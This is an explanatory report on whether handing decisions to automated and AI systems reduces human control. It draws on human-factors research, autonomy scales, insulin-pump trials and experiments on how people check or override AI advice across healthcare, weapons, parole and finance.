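# Does delegating decisions to intelligent systems reduce human control? Healthcare compared with weapons, prisons and finance

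## Delegated decisions and the four domains

Delegation means giving a task or decision to someone or something else while keeping an interest in the outcome and usually some authority over it. Patients delegate to surgeons, and investors delegate to fund managers. For several decades people have also delegated to machines, which now do work that once required trained judgement, such as reading a scan, picking out a target, estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend or selling a large block of shares. People do this because they expect better, faster or cheaper results, but many then worry that the decision is no longer theirs. People disagree about whether control (roughly, the capacity to make a process serve one's goals) falls as these systems improve. Much of the disagreement depends on differences that the word "automation" obscures, including the kind of system, how much of the work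 it does, and what the people around it can still do.

### From fixed rules to agents

This report uses "intelligent system" broadly to mean software that turns information about a case into an output that a skilled person would otherwise produce. The simplest systems follow fixed rules. A bedside monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate passes 130 applies a rule that a person wrote and anyone can read. A risk score combines several facts about a case into one number, using weights that a statistician estimated from past cases. Image readers are usually neural networks, programs that learn their weights from many examples. They can mark a suspicious patch on a scan, but there is no rule for a doctor to inspect.

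All of these produce one output per case, and checking them means asking whether that output is right. But language models generate text and code, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a long passage of either often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Agents carry out many steps in a row, so a person supervising one has to follow its plans and intermediate actions as well as the final result.

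*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an agent, and the two companies it quotes emphasise different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks", a phrase that attributes control to the machine. This report uses the plainer definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), in which an agent is a software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates in an environment and takes actions there.

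Feng and colleagues also distinguish capability, which is how well a system performs, from autonomy, which is the extent to which its designers let it operate without its user's involvement. Designers can set autonomy separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a great deal if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. A system can therefore become more capable without becoming more autonomous, or the reverse, even if the two often increase together in practice.

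### Advice and decision

A parole board that receives a reoffending score gets advice but still makes the decision, whereas a bank whose computer turns down loan applications has delegated the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a finer distinction between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For example, a system can predict that a patient will deteriorate without recommending treatment, or decide on treatment without administering the drug.

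The distinction between advising and deciding is clear in principle but can blur in practice. If a board releases every prisoner with a low score and refuses every prisoner with a high one, the score largely determines the outcome, whoever signs the form. EU data protection rules restrict decisions based solely on automated processing. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it supplied scores to banks, which then made the decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, at least where the lender draws strongly on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper that clarifies the vocabulary of human involvement, treats a score's legal status as separate from its causal role. That seems right, because a person can be causally necessary to an outcome while contributing very little to it.

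Advice can also shape the judgement of the person who receives it. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement independently. A judge with a risk score in the file could have, because the score sits alongside the judge's own legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. A surgeon operating through an augmented-reality display that overlays tissue labels on the field of view could not. Their hardest example is an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its models have reshaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician has full authority to overrule the system but no longer has an entirely separate view of the patient on which to base that decision.

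### Stages and levels of automation

The standard way of describing how much a machine does comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. From level 7 upward the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns afterwards. At level 10 the computer acts without reference to the person.

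The scale has a single dimension, so the machine's share can grow only as the person's share shrinks. This follows from the scale's design and is not evidence about control in practice. The scale also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

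Suppose a hospital patient has a severe infection and falling blood pressure. Software that tracks the monitor readings and raises an alert automates the first stage, gathering information. If it combines the readings with laboratory results to diagnose septic shock, it automates the second, analysis. Recommending a specific drug and dose belongs to the third stage, and delivering the drug through an infusion pump belongs to the fourth. Each stage can be more or less automated.

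| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The screen shows every reading and highlights the unusual ones | The software filters the readings and shows only those that trigger an alert |
| Analysing it | The software lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each | The software gives one diagnosis |
| Choosing an action | The software lists suitable drugs and doses | The software selects one drug and one dose |
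| Carrying it out | The pump delivers a dose that a nurse has entered | The pump starts and adjusts the flow by itself |

The stages are largely independent. A hospital can let software make the diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to a doctor, or it can let a doctor's diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of drug. Researchers call a system's levels of automation across all the stages its "degree of automation". They count a system as more automated if it works at a higher level within a stage or reaches a later stage, with everything else equal. This ranks systems without a unit of measurement, and it cannot rank every pair. For example, it does not determine whether software that delivers a single firm diagnosis and then stops is more or less automated than software that offers loose lists of diagnoses and treatments.

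### Approving, vetoing and setting the rules

The person's role changes between levels 5 and 6 of the old scale in a way the numbering does not show. Baum and Laux compare the person at level 5 to a gate, because nothing happens until they approve. This is usually called having a human "in the loop". At level 6 the person is "on the loop", and Baum and Laux compare them to a switch, because the machine goes ahead unless they stop or redirect it. The two arrangements can look identical on a busy ward, but if the nurse is called away, the patient waits for the drug at level 5 and gets it at level 6, whether or not they should.

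People can also act before a decision comes up. A hospital pharmacist might set a maximum dose and a target blood pressure, then let the pump adjust itself within those limits. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and count it as a way of being on the loop, provided the pharmacist can observe the pump's behavior and revise the limits. They treat a limit that nobody can revise during the system's life as part of the design. Like revising the limits, reviewing the pump's log every week can improve next week's settings but cannot change a dose the patient has already received.

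When nobody can approve or stop an individual decision, many people would say that the human is "out of the loop", even if someone wrote the rules. Human factors researchers use the phrase in an unrelated sense, for an operator who is formally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing. "Human in the loop" also has more than one meaning, and Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three separate traditions. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises a grave action, and in machine learning, the person's responses help to train the model.

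One person can hold several of these positions at once, depending on where one draws the boundary of a decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks a route that the driver can override, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene, though the driver may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Feng and colleagues use a five-step version for language-model agents, with a different role for the user at each step: an operator who directs everything, a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant who gives preferences when prompted, an approver who signs off only on risky steps, and an observer who can watch and, at most, shut the agent down.

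These labels don't measure how much thought people put into approving or watching decisions, so a doctor who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day still counts as a gate.

### One typical decision from each domain

In healthcare, the typical case is reading a scan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that checks CT images of the head for acute bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the images and decides what to do, often under time pressure. Possible errors include a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary intervention. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. Gaube and colleagues note that a hospital could also automate the triage fully, leaving people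 with very little to do.

In weapons, the delegated decision is the selection of a target. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. In Baum and Laux's terms, a weapon without a gate is autonomous even if it has a switch. A semi-autonomous weapon engages a target that a person has selected. The policy, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, applies to both kinds, and to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although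 officials and commentators often cite it as doing so. Usage is looser outside the policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) complains that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the narrower terms.

In the prison case, software estimates a prisoner's chance of reoffending from facts such as age and criminal record, and a judge or parole board considers this score when deciding whether to release the prisoner. As with the scan, a machine analyses and a person decides, but the score concerns what the prisoner might do years later rather than a present fact like the state of a patient's head. The prisoner also did not choose the delegation, and may want a different result from the people who did.

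In finance, a fund manager might want to sell two million shares without driving down the price. The manager chooses what to sell and how much, and a program splits the sale into thousands of small orders, choosing the moment, trading venue and price for each, sometimes within a fraction of a second. Nobody approves the individual orders. The firm's staff set limits beforehand on price and order size, and they can halt the program if they see it going wrong.

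These four decisions are at different points on the scale. The scan reader and the release score stop at analysis, while the autonomous weapon and the trading program also choose and act. Differences in control between the domains could therefore partly reflect how much each has delegated. Doctors might appear to keep more control than traders only because the doctors had delegated less.

### Six questions to ask of a domain

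Even at the same stage and level, delegation can have different results in different settings. Six questions identify the differences that seem most likely to affect control.

1. How much time is there to intervene? A veto is worth only as much as the seconds or days in which someone can use it.
2. Do errors come to light? A missed haemorrhage tends to show itself when the patient gets worse. If a board keeps in prison someone who would never have offended again, nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake.
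3. Can the decision be undone? A firm can buy back shares at some cost, and a nurse can stop a pump, though not retrieve the drug it has already delivered.
4. Does an adversary exploit the system? Tumours do not study the software that looks for them, but an enemy commander or a rival trader may.
5. Can the affected person contest it? That takes knowledge that a system was involved, some account of its reasons, and someone with the authority to change the outcome.
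6. Can trials be run? A hospital can assign patients at random to care with or without a tool and count what happens to them. An army cannot do the same with a war, so claims about weapons have to lean more heavily on tests, exercises and analogy.

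## The control paradox

People who fear that a machine has taken control of a task often introduced the machine to gain more control over the outcome. Ezio Di Nucci named this pattern in *The Control Paradox* (2020).

Di Nucci's paradox is independent of a similar claim that researchers on human operators have made since the 1980s, that the better an automated system gets, the less its overseers can do when it fails. Di Nucci's paradox is about why people adopt a technology and what they then fear, and it could apply to a machine that never improves. The claim about overseers is an empirical one about people's abilities, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone fears.

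### What people fear losing

In the DataEthics interview *Bioethics Professor*, Di Nucci uses self-driving cars and killer robots as examples. Both are meant to improve control over a task, driving or killing, but could reduce it. The medical example is Watson, an IBM program that advises on cancer treatment. Doctors hope for more precise diagnoses and treatments, but fear that Watson will decide who lives and dies.

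Di Nucci proposes delegating selectively. Watson can search for possible diagnoses and treatments, but doctors and patients should make the decision. Di Nucci argues that people can hand over some control but not responsibility, and insists that they must be able to reconstruct and explain every step of an algorithm. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out the neural networks that read scans.

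The book extends the paradox to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives so that government will work better, then feel they have lost control of it. In *Controlling the desire for control*, Innerarity (2022) discusses this parallel and asks what kind of control would let people keep the benefits of both machines and politicians.

### Control without controlling

In an earlier chapter, *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio (2014) argued that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in itself a reason to fear machines. They begin with the human body. A practised tennis player no longer looks at the racket, and someone who has typed the same PIN for years no longer thinks about the digits. Both can leave the details to processes below conscious attention because they have become better at the task. People who master a task therefore have more control over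 it, even though they consciously direct less of what they do.

This sounds contradictory only if control is something people do. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio treat control as a capacity and controlling as an activity, and they argue that people can have either without the other. In one of their examples, a security guard watches the entrance to a bank all night and finds in the morning that robbers got in from underneath. The guard was controlling but had no control. Someone strolling along a pavement has control over every step without doing anything extra to control it.

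Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio then apply the distinction to machines. When a university department installs corridor lights that switch themselves on and off, the staff outsource an activity but may gain control over their energy use, because the lights go off even when people are too lazy or forgetful to switch them off. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio separate the strong claim that outsourcing can increase control from the weaker claim that it need not reduce it. The weaker claim is enough to answer objections to automation as such.

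All this assumes that people keep control of the system as a whole. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think it is enough, for the corridor lights, that the staff chose them at a department meeting and could reverse the choice at another. If university administrators had imposed the lights, the staff would have no control over them, even if the lights suited them perfectly. They think control of the lights does not also require an off-switch, but control of autonomous drones does. A political leader who approved the drones may be responsible for what they do, but does not control them if nobody can shut them down.

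They leave the exact criteria open and suggest that these may vary with context. Time most likely explains the difference. A badly designed light wastes a little electricity before people can meet to change it, but a drone can kill someone in that time. A say in the rules seems to be enough when harm builds slowly and people can undo it, but they also need an off-switch when harm is fast or permanent. An off-switch alone is crude because it only lets people choose between the system as it stands and no system.

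Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also accept that direct control is sometimes better, either because the routines guiding automatic behavior may conflict with the person's wider goals or because an outsider may take over the behavior and turn it against the person. They extend both conditions to robots "with due caution". A trading program that sells quickly when its owner wanted a good price would meet the first condition, and a hacked drone would meet the second.

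An example borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle shows a weak point in the analogy between bodies and machines. People walk on pavements without thinking, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark attends to every movement. The mountaineer can do this partly because years of ordinary walking have kept the same legs in practice. People who delegate to a machine get no practice from its work, so they may be poorly prepared to take over when conditions turn bad.

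### The operator's impossible task

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had described that problem three decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly in the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers who saw human operators as unreliable tried to replace them with automation. Operators still had to do the tasks that designers did not know how to automate, monitor the automatic system, and take over if it went wrong.

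Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than routine operation.

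Monitoring is also difficult. Earlier studies had found that people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. If the computer makes better decisions than the operator, the problem is worse, and Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The computer weighs more factors and works faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is of little use too.

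Good automatic control can hide a fault. If a controller compensates for a slow leak, the readings stay normal, and nobody notices the leak until it grows too large for the controller to offset.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She based this on what psychologists already knew about skill and attention, and did not compare plants to see whether better automation made them safer or less safe. She thought the problems could be avoided. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, and a process that was cheap to stop could shut itself down. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not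 build the plant.

### Endsley's conundrum

Mica Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, turned several decades of such research into a general claim, the automation conundrum. As a system gains more automation and that automation becomes more reliable, its operators are less likely to know what is going on and be able to take over when needed. These two changes can happen separately. Adding automation takes work away from operators, and making it reliable takes away their reasons to check it. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom as causes, all of which increase as the automation improves.

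According to Endsley, the conundrum undermines safety only as long as good performance requires human oversight and intervention. It does not apply to corridor lights, for example, because they need no overseer.

The conundrum also describes only what happens once a takeover is needed, not how often one is needed. As an invented example, suppose a system fails in 1 case in 100 and its overseer rescues 90% of the failures, so 1 case in 1,000 ends badly. A better version fails in 1 case in 1,000, but its less alert overseer rescues only half of the failures, so 1 case in 2,000 ends badly. The overseer has become much worse at the job, as Endsley predicts, but outcomes have improved. If the better version failed in 1 case in 200 and the overseer still rescued half of the failures, however, 1 case in 400 would end badly, and improving the machine would have made outcomes worse.

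If *f* is the failure rate and *r* is the share of failures that the overseer rescues, the rate of bad outcomes is *f* × (1 − *r*). A better machine helps only if *f* falls by a larger factor than (1 − *r*) rises. A modest improvement is therefore dangerous if it is still big enough to make people stop paying attention. This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, which may make the better machine look safer than it is if the remaining failures are the strangest and most severe.

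### Four parts of control

These arguments are about different things that people call control. There are at least four:

1. The results match the person's goals, as when the corridor lights save energy.
2. Someone or something catches the system's errors. The bank guard failed at this while working hard at it.
3. A person can take over the task. Ryle's mountaineer can, and Bainbridge's veteran operator perhaps cannot.
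4. People can withdraw the delegation, through an off-switch or a say in the rules.

Good results alone do not amount to control. Nyholm (2022) describes the idea that AI systems which share our values are, at least to an extent, under our control. That qualification seems right, because the lights that the administrators imposed also served the staff's purposes, but only by luck, and the staff had no remedy if that changed.

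In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which does not require direct control over the AI system itself. They add that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one, and that one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Endsley's conundrum is mainly about catching errors and taking over, so it can be true of a system whose results keep improving. The question of whether delegation reduces control may therefore have no single answer.

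### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Too little insulin lets blood sugar climb, which damages the body over the years, and too much can lower it enough to make a person lose consciousness. An automated system combines a glucose sensor worn on the body, an insulin pump, and an algorithm that keeps adjusting the dose without anyone approving each one.

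Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, set out the steps of this delegation from the patient's point of view.

| System | What the system does | What the patient still manages |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and pump only | Shows glucose readings | All dosing, meals, exercise and equipment faults |
| Low-glucose suspend | Withholds insulin when glucose is low or heading there | High glucose, meals, exercise and equipment faults |
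| Hybrid closed loop | Also gives more insulin when glucose is high | Announcing meals and exercise, and equipment faults |
| Closed loop without meal announcements | Also covers meals | Exercise, changes in insulin sensitivity and equipment faults |
| Closed loop without any announcements | Also copes with exercise, stress and illness | Equipment faults |

Equipment faults stay with the patient at every step, much as Bainbridge's operators kept the jobs that nobody could automate.

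The results improve with delegation. In *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in children and adults*, Wilmot, Ng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 188 people with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes to an automated system or to continued injections. Both groups used glucose sensors. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, had fallen from 8.1% in both groups to 7.2% with the automated system and 8.0% with injections. According to Insulet, which makes the system and funded the trial, its users increased their time in the target range from 39% to 65% of the day, and ended with 5.4 more hours a day in range than the injection group. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. Other adverse events were more common with the automated system (28 of 125 people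 had at least one, against 3 of 63), but the investigators found no safety concerns.

The injection group had neither the pump nor the algorithm, so the pump itself may account for some of the benefit. A trial of two generations of Insulet's pump comes closer to isolating the algorithm's effect. MedTech Dive reports that people with type 1 diabetes spent 73% of the time in range with the older model and 77% with the newer one, whose algorithm can deliver up to 50% more insulin in some situations. In this trial, a more capable machine with more freedom to act produced better results.

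More delegation does not always improve glucose control, though. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had 73 adults use a closed-loop insulin system, then told half of them to stop announcing meals to it. This saved them effort. Their glucose was in the target range 66% of the time, against 69% for those who kept announcing meals, a difference that could be due to chance.

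Delegation makes some errors easier to catch, because the machine catches the patient's. Users in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* (2019) valued their system as a safety net for forgotten doses and miscounted carbohydrates. Catching the machine's errors is harder because the patient and the algorithm depend on the same sensor, so a false reading can mislead both. A finger-prick test provides an independent check, but people are glad to give up such chores. Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues (2024), in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, interviewed 11 people after eight weeks with a system that required no meal announcements. One kept looking at the pump and checking manually at first, but stopped worrying after a day or two.

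Several of the 11 had been anxious about handing over control. One said that people with diabetes do not want to give it up "even though you might not be controlling it well", which is close to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's distinction. All of them came to trust the system. They could still intervene, mainly by changing the glucose target or pressing "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the algorithm deliver more or less insulin for a while. One user wanted a stronger override.

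The ability to take over completely did weaken. Most of the interviewees struggled when the trial ended and they had to count carbohydrates again. For almost all of them the skill returned within days, but one still sometimes forgot mealtime doses several months later. They had lived with diabetes for about 20 years on average, so newer patients may not recover the skill as easily. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of machine-minders was "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. A child who starts on a closed loop soon after diagnosis belongs to a later generation. Clinicians in *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed-loop systems* (2020) raised the same worry about patients who suddenly have to go back to older technology or none. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes a small trial in which the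 one episode of severe low blood sugar during the closed-loop period came while the algorithm was not running. This suggests that the danger lies in the periods when automation stops, though one episode is very little evidence.

A patient can withdraw the delegation by taking off the pump and going back to injections, but injecting well depends on skills that may be fading. Patients also differ in how much say they have over the system's rules. Many commercial algorithms are trade secrets, and Lal and colleagues describe a "one-size-fits-all" approach that leaves little room for personal adjustment. Patients and their families built open-source alternatives whose code anyone can read and whose users can decide meal by meal how much to delegate. One user in *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life Among Loop Users* (2022) preferred such a system to a commercial one because it was "more in my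 control". Commercial systems are moving in the other direction. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet defines a fully closed loop as one that needs no settings from clinicians and no dosing from patients. That would leave the manufacturer with most of the say over how the system behaves.

Results have improved, the patient's ability to take over has probably declined, and the ability to withdraw varies with the product. For most adults with poorly controlled diabetes, this looks like a good trade. Dosing was only a means to staying well, and Chin and colleagues would describe the change as a loss of control at a lower level in exchange for a gain at a higher one.

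### When safeguards add complexity

In another version of the paradox, every alarm, display or supervisor that people add as a safeguard makes the system more complex, and so harder to control. Bainbridge offers some support for this. She thought operators might need "alarms on alarms", but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer too. Endsley recommends keeping automation simple and using it only where necessary.

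The claim fails as a general rule. Low-glucose suspend adds a sensor and a prediction to a plain pump, yet this safeguard protects patients from low blood sugar without requiring them to do anything at the time. Some complexity is also unavoidable. Chin and colleagues draw on the principle of requisite variety from cybernetics, which holds that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs it. A pump that could deliver insulin at only one rate would be simple, but it could not cope with both a large meal and a long run.

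This version of the paradox applies more strongly to safeguards that need a person's attention. If two independent alarms each miss one fault in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if each gives one false alarm a night, the patient wakes up twice. Adding alarms therefore reduces missed faults but increases false alarms, and a patient who is woken too often may switch the alarms off. Three of the people whom Lakshman and colleagues interviewed reported that low-glucose alarms woke them, and two solved the problem by raising their overnight glucose target. A second alarm is also less useful if it isn't independent of the first. If both read the same faulty sensor, they will miss the same fault, and the second will add noise without adding protection.

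## Why people check less as a system becomes more accurate

Checking a machine's work takes time and attention, and the more accurate the machine is, the less often checking finds an error. A person may therefore sensibly choose to check less, even without the boredom and complacency that Endsley blames.

### When checking is worth the cost

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models a recruiter deciding whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. A machine gives a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and high values suggest a good candidate. The recruiter uses the signal to work out the posterior probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can then follow the machine or check at a cost *C*, and a check always reveals whether the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1, and *C* is on the same scale.

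Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the posterior is 95%, hiring without a check goes wrong 5% of the time. The expected loss is 0.05, which is less than *C*, so the check isn't worthwhile. If the posterior is 80%, the expected loss is 0.2 and the check is worthwhile. In general, the recruiter checks only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

The number *a* stands for the machine's precision. For a good candidate, the chance of a signal below *s* is *s*ᵃ, and the signals for bad candidates are the mirror image. When *a* is 1, the signal carries no information. As *a* grows, good candidates' signals bunch up near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. If half of all candidates are good, the posterior is

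*s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

When *a* is 2, the posterior equals *s*, so the recruiter checks whenever the signal is between 0.1 and 0.9. When *a* is 3, the posterior reaches 90% at a signal of 0.75, so the recruiter checks only when the signal is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Precision *a* | Machine alone is right | Cases the recruiter checks | Machine's errors caught | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
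| 2 | 75% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 88% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 79% | 0.7% |

The recruiter catches a smaller share of the machine's errors at each step, but the final results get worse and then better. At the first step, the error rate among unchecked cases roughly halves, from 5% to 2.6%, but the number of unchecked cases triples. At the second step, the rate falls to 0.7%, while the number of unchecked cases grows by only about half. Dell'Acqua proves that accuracy in this model is U-shaped. It is perfect with a useless machine, because the recruiter checks everything, and perfect again with an infallible one.

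The recruiter is better off with each new machine, even when errors rise. Accuracy minus the effort of checking goes from 0.91 to 0.94 to 0.98. Moving from the first machine to the second halves the work but adds a few mistakes per thousand. An employer who cares only about mistakes would consider that move a loss, so whether results have improved depends on whose goals count.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited capacity who can spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. In the model, total output rises with the AI's capability as long as the worker judges that capability correctly. If the worker overrates the AI, a better AI can reduce output over some range of capability, because the worker puts too little effort into each project. If the worker underrates the AI, output still rises, but more slowly.

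The dip in Dell'Acqua's model also depends on how good the checks are. Suppose a check gives the right answer only 95% of the time, and the recruiter allows for this when deciding whether to check. The final error rates for the same three machines are then 5.8%, 4.2% and 1.3%, so results improve with each increase in accuracy. The share of the machine's errors that the recruiter catches still falls, from 86% to 66%. The prediction that people check less is therefore more robust than the prediction that results get worse.

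In Dell'Acqua's model, checks are perfect, so checking never makes a decision worse. Recruiters who underrate the machine therefore make better decisions, because they check more. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model leaves out people who overrule a machine that is more accurate than they are.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on their mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so each decision had a right answer.

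Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy. Recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback after each, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis covers the other 32, which came without feedback, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

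| AI assistance | Recruiters followed the AI | Recruiters were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The effect on decisions is much less certain. The two groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that took the recruiter's confidence into account. The weaker AI's users did better on that scale, but the difference was only borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

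The experiment gives good evidence that a more accurate AI made people spend less time, and weak evidence that it made their decisions worse. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) goes further, reporting that recruiters with the better AI decided worse than those with no AI at all. In Dell'Acqua's results, however, recruiters with the better AI were right slightly more often than those with none.

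### Too little checking or too much

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) compares the recruiters with the AI working alone. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time, so their interventions lowered accuracy by 11 points. Recruiters who used the weaker AI corrected about as many errors as they introduced. The effect was clearest with the almost perfect AI, whose advice recruiters rejected in about 15% of cases, almost always wrongly.

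If recruiters followed the advice of an 85% accurate AI in 74% of cases and were right 74% of the time, then in every hundred applications they corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overrode about 18 of its 85 right answers. By the same calculation, recruiters using the weaker AI corrected 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe when recruiters working alone are right 72% of the time. The published follow rates and accuracies may not fit together exactly, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

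Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would replicate. The instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as with different percentages. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Nobody can tell whether the recruiters reacted to the wording, the percentages or both.

Dell'Acqua and Collins could both be right, because they make different comparisons. Dell'Acqua compares people using a better AI with people using a worse one, and concludes that people can become worse at catching errors when the AI is more accurate. The remedy would be to keep people alert, perhaps even by giving them a deliberately weaker AI. Collins compares people using an AI with the AI alone, and concludes that letting people override it makes the results worse. This would favor taking people out of simple prediction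 tasks, which would improve results, one part of control, but give up another part, a person who can catch an error in an individual case.

Collins's remedy is easy to recommend here because Dell'Acqua had the applicants' test scores. A real employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so it may not know that an AI is right 85% of the time or notice if its accuracy falls to 70%. The employer also wants more than mathematical ability. Removing the recruiters would preserve control only if somebody kept measuring the AI's accuracy against what the employer wants.

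A later experiment on detecting lies fits Collins's reading. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw predictions from a model that was about 90% accurate were right only 76% of the time. They remained less accurate than the model even when given information about its accuracy and confidence.

### A larger test

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested both ideas on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, with a link to a Google search. They also saw an estimated probability that each statement was true, based on answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were true.

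Agarwal and colleagues found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be. Dell'Acqua predicts this drop in effort, but it harmed people's own judgement only slightly, too little to outweigh the benefit of better information. They found no advantage in hiding the AI's assessments or making them less precise.

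The larger problem was that people gave the AI too little weight. Whenever its probability fell below 33% or rose above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They mostly overrated their own evidence, and 29% of the statements they declared certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People did help when the AI's probability was close to even. At 50%, the AI is no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time.

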